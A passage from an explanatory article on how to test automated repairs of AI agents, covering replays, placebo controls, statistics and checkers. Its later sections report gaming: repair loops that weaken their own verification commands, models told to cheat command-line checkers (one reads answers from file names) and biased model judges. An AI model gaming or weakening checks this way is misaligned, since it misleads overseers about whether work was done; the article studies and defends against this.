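- **The threshold applies to each case separately.** From the first quarter to the last, the average advantage fell by 0.033. If every task had lost that much, none would have reached 0.05.
- **A replay may not recreate the conditions of live work.** If the agent did worse because it was looking up and reading too many rules, a stored case may not lead it to look up the same ones.

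The threshold is the easiest of these to fix, by limiting the average change as well as the change in each case. Zhou and colleagues' rule has limits of this kind. It stops a patch that lowers F1 by more than 0.3 points over 545 queries, even if the patch harms no single query very much.

Their system also tests accepted patches together before applying any of them. It ranks the patches that passed on their own, mainly by how clearly they beat the current version on their target queries. It applies the best one to a trial copy of the guidelines, then adds the next and runs all the tests again. If the combination fails any test, the system removes the patch it just added and tries the next one. In the bank example, it would keep the higher-ranked rule and drop the conflicting one, provided that some test query involved both. The tests take hours because every combination that survives has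 to complete three runs of all 545 queries.

Performance can still decline slowly under combined testing, because each batch's new guidelines are compared only with those in force when the batch began. Each batch is allowed to lose 0.3 points in F1, so nine batches could in principle lose 2.7 points without any of them exceeding the limit. The 0.02 loss that Sage-Evolve allows can add up in the same way. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every new version with a fixed older one.

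Another approach is to limit how many repairs go into the prompt at once. Zhou and colleagues' system holds at most 100 guidelines and adds no more than three to the prompt at each of its two stages, choosing them by item type and by their similarity to the query. Without selection by type, the share of searches for unavailable items that wrongly returned a match rose from 15.2% to 27.5%. Using one shared set of guidelines for both stages was worse than using none. F1 fell from 0.816 to 0.597, while the original system without guidelines scored 0.643.

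Some repairs also need to be removed. Zhou and colleagues' guidelines grew from 43 to 62 during the month, and later patches had to correct or delete four of them because one was out of date and three applied too broadly.

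## Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Agents often succeed on a second try with nothing changed, so a passing replay is only evidence that a repair worked if the agent would probably have failed without the repair.

Suppose the bank's agent recovers unaided in 20% of reruns of a failed case. A repair that does nothing will pass one replay in five. If the developer allows three tries and counts any success, the useless repair has a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³). Testing many candidate repairs also makes a false pass more likely. Even if unaided recovery is only 10%, a developer who tests ten useless repairs once each has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

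How often failed tasks succeed on another try without a repair varies too much to guess. Luan and colleagues found that plain reruns rescued only 6.9% of failed web tasks within three attempts. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) studied programs that a language model writes to control a simulated robot arm. Asking for a new program, with no feedback about the old one, rescued 68.3% of 252 failures within five retries. With a larger model, it rescued 52 of 55 failures on a stacking task, leaving only three for a repair to fix.

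Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 cases failed at least once. At that rate, an acceptance rule that required two protected cases to pass would reject a harmless repair 77% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know how often protected cases fail without any change, as well as how often target cases recover without one.

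### One step against three whole reruns

Luan and colleagues wanted to know how much of what earlier work called repair was just resampling. They tested three methods that restart the whole task, using the same 536 failures from three agent frameworks that they had used to test SymTrace. Each method had up to three attempts and stopped at the first success. The plain rerun gave the agents no information about the failure. The self-reflection version showed them their earlier answer and asked them to consider why it might be wrong. The critic version also told them to check their assumptions and evidence.

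Luan and colleagues' own method, SymTrace, gets only one attempt. Fixed rules check each completed step for four symptoms: breaking a task constraint, repeating an action without progress, carrying on past an unresolved error, and acting against a stated plan. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace replays the recorded run up to that point and adds an instruction that names the symptom and cites the evidence. It never uses the correct answer or the checker's verdict.

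The controls were the same kind of replay, started from a random step and from the last step, with a generic instruction to check the step and correct any issue.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious step, with symptom and evidence | 1 | 20.15% |
| Random step, generic instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step, generic instruction | 1 | 1.31% |
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
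| Self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic | Up to 3 | 3.73% |

The localized method did best in all three frameworks. In AG2, where its lead over plain reruns was smallest, it repaired 24 failures that the reruns missed and missed 10 that the reruns repaired. If the two methods were equally good, these 34 cases should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 2.4% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the cases where both methods succeeded or both failed, because they don't show which is better.

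The experiment does not show why the localized method worked. The method differs from the random-step control in both where it intervenes and what instruction the agents receive, so the gain could come from finding the right step, giving better guidance, or both. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this. To separate the two effects, they would need to test the generic instruction at the suspicious step and the evidence-based instruction at a random one.

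Telling a repair from a lucky rerun would also require a replay from the suspicious step with no instruction. The unrepaired SymTrace replays came close, but the paper reports how often the same failure came back in them, not how often the run succeeded. The low rates for the random-step and last-step controls suggest that few of these replays succeeded.

The whole-task reruns may also have been a weak comparison. Their prompts ended by asking for only the final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from looking for that evidence. In CrewAI, plain reruns repaired 7 of 184 failures. With at least one attempt for each of those 7 and three for each of the other 177, there should have been at least 538 attempts. The log contains only 254 model calls for these reruns, compared with 466 for the localized method's single attempts. Either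 the log is incomplete or many reruns ended before they reached the model.

At least one of the few successes among the plain reruns was luck. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. In the plain rerun, the agent answered 30%, noting that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. With self-reflection and with the critic prompt, the agents replied that they couldn't determine the rate, and the checker marked both answers as failures.

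### Advice that helps whatever went wrong

A repair can beat a plain rerun without addressing the failure if it contains advice that would help any attempt at the task. Aphale and Singh tested this on robot tasks that involve lifting and stacking cubes. After each failure, a simple program assigns one of 14 labels, such as a grasp that didn't hold the object, and looks up the fixed instruction for that label. The simulator resets the scene, and the model writes a new program with the instruction in its prompt. For comparison, they gave the model instructions from other failed runs of the same task, with a different label wherever possible.

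| What the prompt contained after a failure | Recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 68.3% |
| Instructions for the failures that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Instructions for other failures | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |

The instructions clearly helped, but matching them to the failure made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of matching runs from −6.3 to +4.8 percentage points, so a small benefit is possible. A developer who compared the matched instructions only with plain retries would probably have credited the diagnosis with the whole 17-point gain.

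If the advice is useful whatever went wrong, there is no reason to wait for a failure before giving it. On 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh used the guided prompt from the start, and success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. The guided prompt also worded the basic request differently, which may explain part of that gain. After up to six attempts, 92.4% of the scenes had succeeded, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure, a difference that could be due to chance.

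General advice can also hurt performance on tasks it doesn't suit. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard instruction after a failed grasp was to grip the object at its centre. The recovery rate was 82.5% with the instructions and 97.5% without them.

The same control would work for a bank agent. The developer could replay a failed deposit with guidance written for a failed address change. If the agent recovers as often as it does with the deposit guidance, the deposit guidance probably isn't working for the reason the developer thinks.

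### Subtracting a placebo

A placebo replay measures unaided recovery directly. It restores the same state through the same machinery as the real test and continues without the repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around this comparison. A language model reads the full trace of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. ReplayRCA restores the environment to just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue alone. The score is

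ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, aₜ is the agent's original action and a′ is the replacement. Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each action gets k = 5 continuations. The second term is the placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same process.

The failed runs come from a simulated back office for an online shop. In one of them, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail. Of the 13 models that diagnosed this run, nine replaced the e-mail at step 43. Seven of these replacements succeeded in all five continuations, while the placebo succeeded in one of five, so each scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo runs did, so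 it scored −60. Without the placebo runs, this change would have looked useless rather than harmful.

The two placebo rates differ because the placebo at step 43 sends the faulty e-mail again, while the placebo at step 42 repeats the refund and leaves the agent free to write a better e-mail. If the chosen step is the mistake, ReplayRCA's placebo repeats it, so the placebo doesn't measure how often the agent would have avoided the mistake by trying that step again.

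This matters to a developer who would otherwise just restart the agent. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's original action there, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 55.8% for the best model's replacements. The best model's advantage over a restart from a random step is therefore about 28 points, much less than its placebo-adjusted score of 51.3.

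A failure that often goes away by itself is a poor test of a diagnosis, so Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and dropped the case if more than one replay succeeded. This left 62 of the 78 repeated failures, with a mean unaided success rate of 3.5%.

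That 3.5% is probably a little too low, because the same five replays determined which cases stayed. A failure with a true recovery rate of 40% would pass the filter about a third of the time. The scores don't have this bias, since every placebo uses new continuations. But because of the filter, the results apply to failures that tend to recur on replay. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect cases from a stronger agent, only three failures in 210 first attempts recurred, and these recovered in 60%, 80% and 80% of replays.

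Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval roughly 40 to 63), and the lowest of the 13 models scored +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a single action can fix about half of these persistent failures, but weak evidence about which model is best at finding that action.

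Comparing a repair with a placebo can also show that most of its apparent success would have happened anyway. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) reports four small tests in ALFWorld, a simulated household, in which the agent's own model reflected on its action or made a new plan. The repairs succeeded in 8 of 32 cases, but only one case had a better result than letting the agent continue.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

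Most repairs depend on a guess about what went wrong, and a replay can test the guess along with the repair. DoVer, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, describe, does this for groups of agents directed by a central planner. It splits a failed run wherever the planner made a new plan, because each plan may have failed for its own reason. For each part, a language model suggests a faulty step and a cause, then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step. DoVer restores a checkpoint, applies the edit and continues the run three times. The results lead to one of four verdicts:

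- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the edit and get at least 20% further through the task's milestones.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and although the agents follow the edit in at least two runs, they make less progress than that.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agents didn't follow the edit.

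Ma and colleagues tested 234 hypotheses on web and research tasks. The interventions validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive.

One refuted hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed it to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the runs still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

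Their main experiments have no placebo, so some of the validated hypotheses may be lucky reruns. If the agents recovered unaided 20% of the time, a useless edit would succeed in at least two of three runs 10.4% of the time. With 234 useless edits, that would produce about 24 false validations, half the number reported. At 10% recovery, it would produce about 7. Ma and colleagues did try two methods that critique the final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. But neither went back to an earlier step, so we can't infer from this how often the agents would have recovered from DoVer's checkpoints.

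An edit that fails on replay also does not prove that the diagnosis was wrong, because the edit may have been a poor fix for a correctly diagnosed fault.

Repairing an agent at the step where a change has the largest effect can fail, and AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) show why in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*. They studied an agent that retrieves frames from a long video, describes them in text and answers questions from the description. They replayed this process with the frames scrambled and, as a control, with the frames intact. The answer changed in 63.9% of replays with scrambled frames and in 34.6% with intact ones. The 29.3-point difference is the effect of losing the evidence, and it was stable over three separate runs of the experiment.

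However, this sensitivity was a poor predictor of which individual answers could be fixed. AlHamidi and colleagues selected the 538 questions where scrambling changed the answer no more often than the sham did, and had a second model reconsider them using the same evidence. It corrected 98 wrong answers and made 57 right ones wrong, a net gain of 7.6 per 100 questions. Randomly chosen sets of the same size gained 5.1 to 5.3 per 100 on average, and the difference could be due to chance. Using ten replays per condition instead of three made the scores more precise, but the selection rule worked less well.

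The bank's agent could mislead a developer in the same way. If the developer replayed the run with a false customer balance, the agent would probably act differently from the original run every time. That would show that the balance affects the outcome, but if the original balance was correct, nothing at that step needs repair.

### What a few replays can rule out

Suppose a repair has passed every replay of a protected session. If it really breaks a share p of such sessions, the chance of n clean replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest regression rate that the test can't reasonably exclude:

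p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean independent replays | 95% upper bound on the regression rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Five clean replays can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a repair that breaks four sessions in ten. The Self-Healing Harness replays at most two protected cases per rule, so a clean result there excludes only rules that break most cases. When the number of clean replays, n, is larger, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

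The bound also assumes that the replays are independent and resemble the sessions the agent will handle in service. Sixty replays of one customer's deposit show how reliably the repaired agent handles that deposit, but they reveal little about how it handles other customers. Replaying sixty different sessions once each gives a much better estimate of the overall regression rate.

If the protected sessions sometimes fail without the repair, the developer has to compare two success rates instead. With k replays of each kind, the variance of the measured difference is

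[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / k

where p₁ is the success rate with the repair and p₀ the rate without it. AlHamidi and colleagues derive the same formula for their video replays. Suppose a repair raises the success rate on one failed case from 20% to 60%. With five replays of each kind, the standard error is 28 points, so the measured gain could easily be 10 points or 70. Getting the standard error down to 10 points takes 40 replays of each kind. False gains are common too. With an unaided recovery rate of 20%, a completely useless repair would look at least 40 points better than its placebo in 11% of these five-against-five tests.

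Pairing the repaired and placebo runs by giving them the same random seed can reduce the noise. Suppose the bank's test server times out at random. If only the repaired run hits a timeout, the repair looks worse by chance. With a shared seed, both runs can hit the same timeout, which then largely cancels out of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues' search system pairs its runs this way.

A shared seed helps less once the runs diverge, because the repaired agent may make different requests and so use the random numbers in a different order. A developer can still pair runs by their starting point. *Sentry* (2026) describes a test with 200 checkpoints from four benchmarks. One copy of each checkpoint continues with the repair and the other without it, and neither receives further help. Because both copies have the same history, differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison.

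Replays of one failure don't count as separate failures. Ten replays of each of 20 failures are still a sample of 20, and a repair that works on all 20 may fail on the next. Canale and Soulis account for this by resampling whole cases instead of individual continuations when they calculate their intervals.

### Choosing among many candidates

A system that tests several repairs and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how good that repair is. Suppose ten candidates are all useless, the agent recovers unaided 20% of the time, and each candidate gets five replays. The best of the ten will succeed in about 49% of its replays on average. It looks like a strong repair compared with the placebo rate of 20%, but it will succeed in only 20% of further replays on average.

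The simplest remedy is to choose the repair with one set of replays and measure it with another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, do this for repairs that replace a single action. In most of their tests, they run each candidate ten times, use five of the runs to choose the best one, and score it on the other five. They average the results over 50 random splits of the runs.

A developer who wants to know whether any of the candidates works can also set a stricter standard for each one. Allowing each candidate a 0.5% chance of passing by luck keeps the chance of accepting a useless repair below 5% over ten candidates. If 10% of runs recover without a repair, requiring three passes in a row meets this standard, because a useless repair would pass only 0.1% of the time. But a good repair that works 70% of the time would pass only 34% of the time. Requiring at least five passes in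 ten replays takes more replays, but it accepts the good repair 95% of the time and a useless one only 0.16% of the time.

Dividing the permitted error equally in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. Canale and Soulis use Holm's method, as do Liao and Liang, which is a little less strict. It sorts the results by p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/m, the next below 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With ReplayRCA's 78 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have had to be below about 0.06%.

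The replays also have to use the agent that will run the repair. Liao and Liang tested replays with a different model, measuring net gain over the original action as ReplayRCA does. For a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, choosing repairs from five of its own runs per candidate raised the probability of success by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. Choosing from five runs of the larger Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.25 of that gain. In one example, the larger model already succeeded from the first step without help, so a repair at that step didn't improve its result, even though it was the best place to help the smaller agent.

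A newer version of the same agent was an even worse substitute. Liao and Liang trained the agent for one round on successful repairs, then used its runs to choose repairs for the previous version, which lost 0.55 to 0.60 of the gain. On τ²-bench, using a different model lost only 0.03, but choosing carefully gained only 0.10 there.

More replays didn't make up for using a different model from the agent's. In ALFWorld, twenty runs of the 14B model per candidate were no more useful than two runs of the 7B agent itself.

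## Checks that let a wrong repair through

A successful replay shows only that the repaired agent satisfies the checker, even if the replay closely matches the original run and the developer repeats it often enough to rule out luck. Whether that means the repair is correct depends on what the checker measures.

Take the $25 deposit again. The account is empty, and the agent's call fails because it leaves out the amount. Suppose a repair system proposes three different changes to the deposit tool:

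| What the tool does when the amount is missing | No error message in the trace | Balance ends at $25 | With a $40 check, balance ends at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "deposit received" and does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Assumes that the amount is $25 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Rejects the call and names the missing field, so the agent tries again | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the last repair is correct. A checker that looked for error messages would reject it and accept the other two. A checker that compared final balances would do better, but if it ran only the recorded case, it would still accept a tool that credits $25 for every check.

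The problem is older than language models. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi et al., 2015) re-examined patches that early repair programs had accepted because they passed a test suite, and found that most were wrong.

*SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025) grades checks on security fixes by how much they cover. Level 1 confirms that the application still runs, level 2 repeats the original attack, level 3 adds regression tests, and level 4 looks for vulnerabilities with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs. Level 5 covers the whole class of fault. On this scale, replaying a target case is level 2 and replaying protected cases is level 3. The $40 check is a small step towards level 5 because it tests a variation on the failure.

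### Four checks on the same patch

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, describe a repair system that reports four checks separately. ORCA repairs applications made of many small services that call one another. It starts from telemetry, which is the logs, request records and resource measurements that the services produce. It compares the telemetry of a failed run with that of a normal one and uses the differences as the fault's signature. A language model then writes a patch, and ORCA checks it in four ways:

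1. **Validity:** the patch applies to the files it is meant to change.
2. **Correctness:** the patched code passes tests written for the fault, or matches the code from before the fault. This check is available only for faults that the researchers planted in code.
3. **Intact tests:** the patch doesn't edit test files, delete tests or weaken what they require.
4. **Telemetry replay:** ORCA deploys the patched application, sends it the same traffic, and measures whether the signature has shrunk.

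Gao and colleagues planted 100 faults in the Python code of a demonstration shop. They ran ORCA on these faults alongside AutoCodeRover, an earlier repair agent:

| Check | ORCA | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 96 | 96 |
| Correctness | 58 | 56 |
| Intact tests | 100 | 100 |
| Telemetry replay | 95 | 83 |

A developer who used only one of these signals could conclude, depending on which one, that the systems are equally good or that ORCA is clearly better, and that they fix nearly all the faults or little more than half. At least 37 of the 95 ORCA patches that passed the telemetry replay failed the correctness check. Some of these patches may still be good repairs, because a Python patch counted as correct only if it restored the altered method, and other fixes may have been possible.

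Telemetry also misses some faults. In a second application, written in Java, some of the planted faults changed methods' return values, and repeated recordings showed no clear difference in telemetry. A wrong account balance could easily be such a fault, since the request succeeds at normal speed without logging an error. The tests were much more informative. ORCA wrote patches for 98 of the 100 Java faults, but only 32 applied and compiled, and 30 of those passed the tests.

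The number of repairs that pass also depends on how strict the check is. On 225 planted configuration faults, 210 of ORCA's patches passed the telemetry replay when any reduction in the signature counted. Only 131 passed when the signature had to fall below 10% of its level in the failed run and the application had to keep working as expected.

When nobody planted the fault, someone has to read the patch to check that it addresses the fault. Gao and colleagues also used 150 cases based on real incidents, 94 of which were variations on a few originals. ORCA's patches reduced the signature in 45 cases, and the researchers confirmed by hand inspection that 31 of these patches addressed the fault. The other 14, almost a third, weakened the symptoms without a confirmed repair.

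Comparing a patch with the developers' own fix is an unreliable check. Of the 31 confirmed repairs, 20 changed none of the files the developers had changed. In one incident, a web front end was producing a flood of useless records about file access. The developers turned the recording off in the code, and ORCA turned it off through a deployment setting, which worked equally well. But if those records had been warnings about a real fault, turning them off would have been a wrong repair that shrank the signature just as much.

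### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified, which several of the studies above use to measure coding agents, contains many tests that reject correct work. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, even if every test outside the audit is sound. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the tasks that models often fail are the most likely to have faulty tests.

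A test that fails correct work does the most damage when it supplies a target case, because the repair system then tries to fix an agent that isn't broken. An acceptance rule that requires a pass on this case will reject every sound candidate. A candidate that does pass may have adapted the agent to a quirk of the test, which could make the agent worse at everything else.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reviewed it in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a pipeline that examines models' attempts, task details and failure traces to flag likely flaws in the evaluation. A developer can do this on a small scale by reading each recorded failure before making it a target case, to confirm that the agent was at fault.

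### When a repair weakens its own check

A repair system can also pass a check by making it easier. This is a particular risk when the system may edit the check, as in *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). BootstrapAgent works out how to set up an unfamiliar code repository and saves the steps for later agents. It writes setup commands, diagnostic checks and a command to verify that the project works. If a run fails, a language model revises these files, including the verification command. After several failures, the model might replace the project's tests with a command that only prints a version number, which would pass whether or not the project works.

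To prevent this, BootstrapAgent settles on a plan before any repairs start. It bases the plan on the repository's documentation, build files and automated tests, and records the evidence for each decision. After every repair, a sanity check compares the new files with the plan, the evidence and the strongest test that can run locally. If the repair has weakened a test that the evidence supports, the model has to write another repair.

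The sanity check caught 11 false successes among 212 repositories, or about 5%. There were 5 among 122 repositories in one benchmark, 4 among 50 in another and 2 among 40 in a third. Overall, BootstrapAgent produced a setup that passed its final test for 197 repositories. The 11 include only the weakened checks that BootstrapAgent detected, so the count doesn't show how many got through.

As a second safeguard, BootstrapAgent requires the final version of its setup script to pass in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier attempts. It makes its repairs in a running container that still holds the packages installed in previous rounds. This saves a lot of time, but a script that doesn't install everything it needs may work only there. When Fu and colleagues removed the fresh-container requirement, the number of successes fell by four.

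They also found that repeated repairs on large or poorly documented repositories tended to remove the current error without producing a setup that worked elsewhere. For example, the model might skip a package that wouldn't install or guess a version number. Such repairs can clear the error without fixing the setup, just as the deposit tool returns "deposit received" but does nothing.

ORCA's check for tampered tests found far less tampering, flagging at most one case in 100 for any of the systems that Gao and colleagues compared. One possible reason is that their benchmark supplied the tests, whereas BootstrapAgent's model writes its own verification command. However, the two studies differ in many other ways.

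### Repairing the checker itself

A checker that accepts wrong work needs a repair too, and that repair can make it reject correct work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how often checkers need such repairs. They told three models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the required work. A judge model classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheating, and 409 of the tasks had at least one successful cheat. One of these tasks required a script that diagnosed faulty disks, and a script passed by ignoring the diagnostic data and reading the answer from file names such as "healthy_ssd".

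These models were instructed to cheat, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat in ordinary use. But a repair system that tries candidates until one passes is also searching for whatever the checker accepts, so it may find a gap like this without anyone intending it.

To close the gaps, Zeng and colleagues first move the checker into a separate environment that the agent can't modify, and copy over only the agent's output. One agent then looks for a way to cheat, and another patches the checker to stop it. Each patch has to get through three gates before the next round begins:

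- **Patch review** rejects a patch that removes or weakens a real requirement without an adequate replacement, hides the tests, or changes what it means to complete the task.
- **Replay of legitimate solutions** runs the patched checker on a stored set of honest solutions, all of which have to pass. They serve as the checker's protected cases.
- **A fresh attempt** gives the original task to a solver that sees neither the reference solution nor the checker's code. The solver has to complete the task and pass.

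Zeng and colleagues removed the gates one at a time and then all together to measure what each contributed. They tested the resulting checkers on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that had made the repairs. The last column gives the results when the model was trying to cheat and could read the checker's code.

| Checker | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating attempts that passed |
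|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Repaired with all three gates | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| Without replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| Without the fresh attempt | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| Without patch review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| Without any gates | 71.2% | 57.5% |

The checker repaired without gates stopped the most cheating, partly because it rejected honest attempts too. Under it, Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts at 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 tasks when all the gates were in place. A developer who looked only at how much cheating each checker stopped would have chosen the one repaired without gates.

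No single gate accounts for much of the 20-point difference in honest passes. Removing replay lowered honest passes by 3.6 points, and removing either of the other two gates did not lower them. The gates probably overlap, so when one is missing, the other two catch most of the same bad patches. Each row also covers only about 306 attempts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

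In at least one case, the fresh attempt caught a problem that replay missed. The task was to write a command-line program that classifies images, and a patched checker had accepted all 11 stored solutions. The fresh solver's program depended on a file that the patched checker no longer collected, so an honest solution failed. The system rejected the patch, the repairing agent put the file back on the list of files to collect, and both the stored solutions and a new attempt then passed. Stored solutions, like a bank's protected cases, protect only the ways of doing a task that someone has already recorded.

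Even with all three gates, the repaired checkers were far from secure against a model that could read their code. When Opus 5 couldn't see the code and had no hints, its success rate at cheating fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. This drop is a good reason to keep a checker's code away from the agent whose repairs it tests.

### When the checker is a language model

The Self-Healing Harness gets most of its scores from language-model judges. While developing it on AppWorld, Tayebati and colleagues found that the judges were marking the agent down for using the harness. The agent has to make extra tool calls to read a notice or look up a rule, and these calls change nothing in the apps. In 14% of a sample of written explanations, the judges blamed these calls for a poor result. They also gave 31 unjustified scores of zero.

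Tayebati and colleagues then added instructions to treat the calls as neutral. Of 4,800 explanations sampled after the change, about eight (0.17%) blamed the calls, and there was one unjustified zero. The judges still mentioned the calls in 2,251 explanations, so they hadn't stopped detecting them. All the published comparisons use the corrected instructions.

Running more replays doesn't average out a constant error like this one. If the agent had proposed a rule to stop reading its notices, the judges would have scored the replays higher, and the rule could have passed as an improvement. Tayebati and colleagues argue that a false alarm can't make a rule permanent by itself, because rules must pass a separate test to stay. But that replay test uses the same metrics that raise the alarm, so a consistent bias would affect both. The team found this bias by reading the judges' explanations,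 and the scores alone wouldn't have revealed it.

A model that judges its own repair may also repeat the misunderstanding that led to it. In AgentTether's banking example, the agent blamed the account information for a failed deposit when the deposit amount was missing. If it had judged its own repair, it might well have checked whether the account information now looked right and overlooked the missing amount again.

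The other systems in this section also limit the repairing model's influence on the verdict, as the Self-Healing Harness does by keeping its test program out of the agent's reach. BootstrapAgent runs its commands in a container, bases the verdict on the outcome, and uses the sanity check to make sure the commands still test something. Zeng and colleagues' fresh solver starts without the repairing agent's context, so it can't inherit that agent's assumptions about how a solution should look.

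None of these studies measured how much worse a model is at judging its own repairs than at judging another model's. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to decide which cheating attempts counted, including its own. In their earlier survey of the 1,860 tasks, they checked a judge model's verdicts by hand on the first 49 tasks with a reported cheat and found no false accusations. They did not report checking for cheats the judge missed, though that check would matter more to a developer who wants to keep wrong repairs out.

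A developer who has to rely on a model to judge the repair should at least use a separate session that doesn't contain the repairing model's reasoning. A different model is preferable, though two models can miss the same errors. The evidence the judge sees may matter even more. If it reads only the conversation, it will see "deposit received" and probably accept the tool that does nothing. If the final balance is included, any model would have the evidence to reject that tool.

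## Applying the repair and watching it run

A repair that has passed its replays can still fail when it replaces the agent people are using, because the live agent has things the test copies lacked, such as users' stored data and real traffic. MOSS, the system that rewrites an agent's source code, covers the whole path from the first failure to the rollback.

### From a batch of failures to a new version

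MOSS works on OpenClaw, an agent that a person uses through chat channels such as Slack. To find failures, a scheduled scan divides recent conversations into chunks, and a model scores how well the agent handled each one. A user's complaint also triggers a scan of that conversation. Badly handled chunks go into a batch, which by default closes once it holds eight.

An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then locates the fault, plans a change, reviews the plan, writes the code and reviews the code. MOSS keeps these stages in a fixed order and builds the result into a container image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs to run. It starts several short-lived containers from this image, and the agent in each one attempts the tasks in the batch several times. These containers have no connection to the live agent or the user's data. If the repair succeeds, the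 same image goes into service, so users get exactly the code that MOSS tested.

This test is weaker than most of the acceptance rules described earlier. A model scores the new runs against transcripts of the original failures rather than fresh runs of the old version, so a lucky rerun counts as an improvement. The trials also include only failures, with no protected cases. If several rounds of repair bring no further progress, MOSS puts forward the best version so far, even if it hasn't fixed the whole batch.

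MOSS announces in the chat that a new version is ready and changes nothing until the user agrees. Before agreeing, the user can read the plan, the code changes and the scores. However, someone who uses an agent to manage their e-mail may not be able to judge a change to the agent's source code.

### The swap and the live check

Once the user agrees, a supervisor program stops the old container and starts the new one. The supervisor runs outside the container because a program that has stopped can't start its own replacement. The user's sessions, memory, credentials and settings are in separate storage, which the supervisor attaches unchanged to the new container. It then checks the new version:

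1. For up to 90 seconds, the supervisor probes the new container every 5 seconds.
2. Each probe makes four checks: the container is running, its last heartbeat signal is no more than 30 seconds old, and two status commands to the agent software succeed.
3. After three consecutive passes, MOSS commits to the new version.
4. If that doesn't happen within the window, the supervisor returns to the last good image. It looks this image up in a separate record, so an outdated swap request can't trap the system in a loop of rollbacks.

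Three probes in a row span only ten seconds, so MOSS can commit to a new version before that version has handled any user messages.

*MOSS* reports one case study, with four office tasks from a public benchmark. The agent had to check whether support tickets met their deadlines, and find out why some restocking jobs were failing. Each task came in a Chinese and an English version. The old agent often gave half-complete answers, partly because it combined several lookups into one shell command and then mixed up the results. The repair added 177 lines of code. They block such combined commands and give the agent a hint when a result covers several items. Each score below is the mean of three trials on a scale from 0 to 1:

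| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

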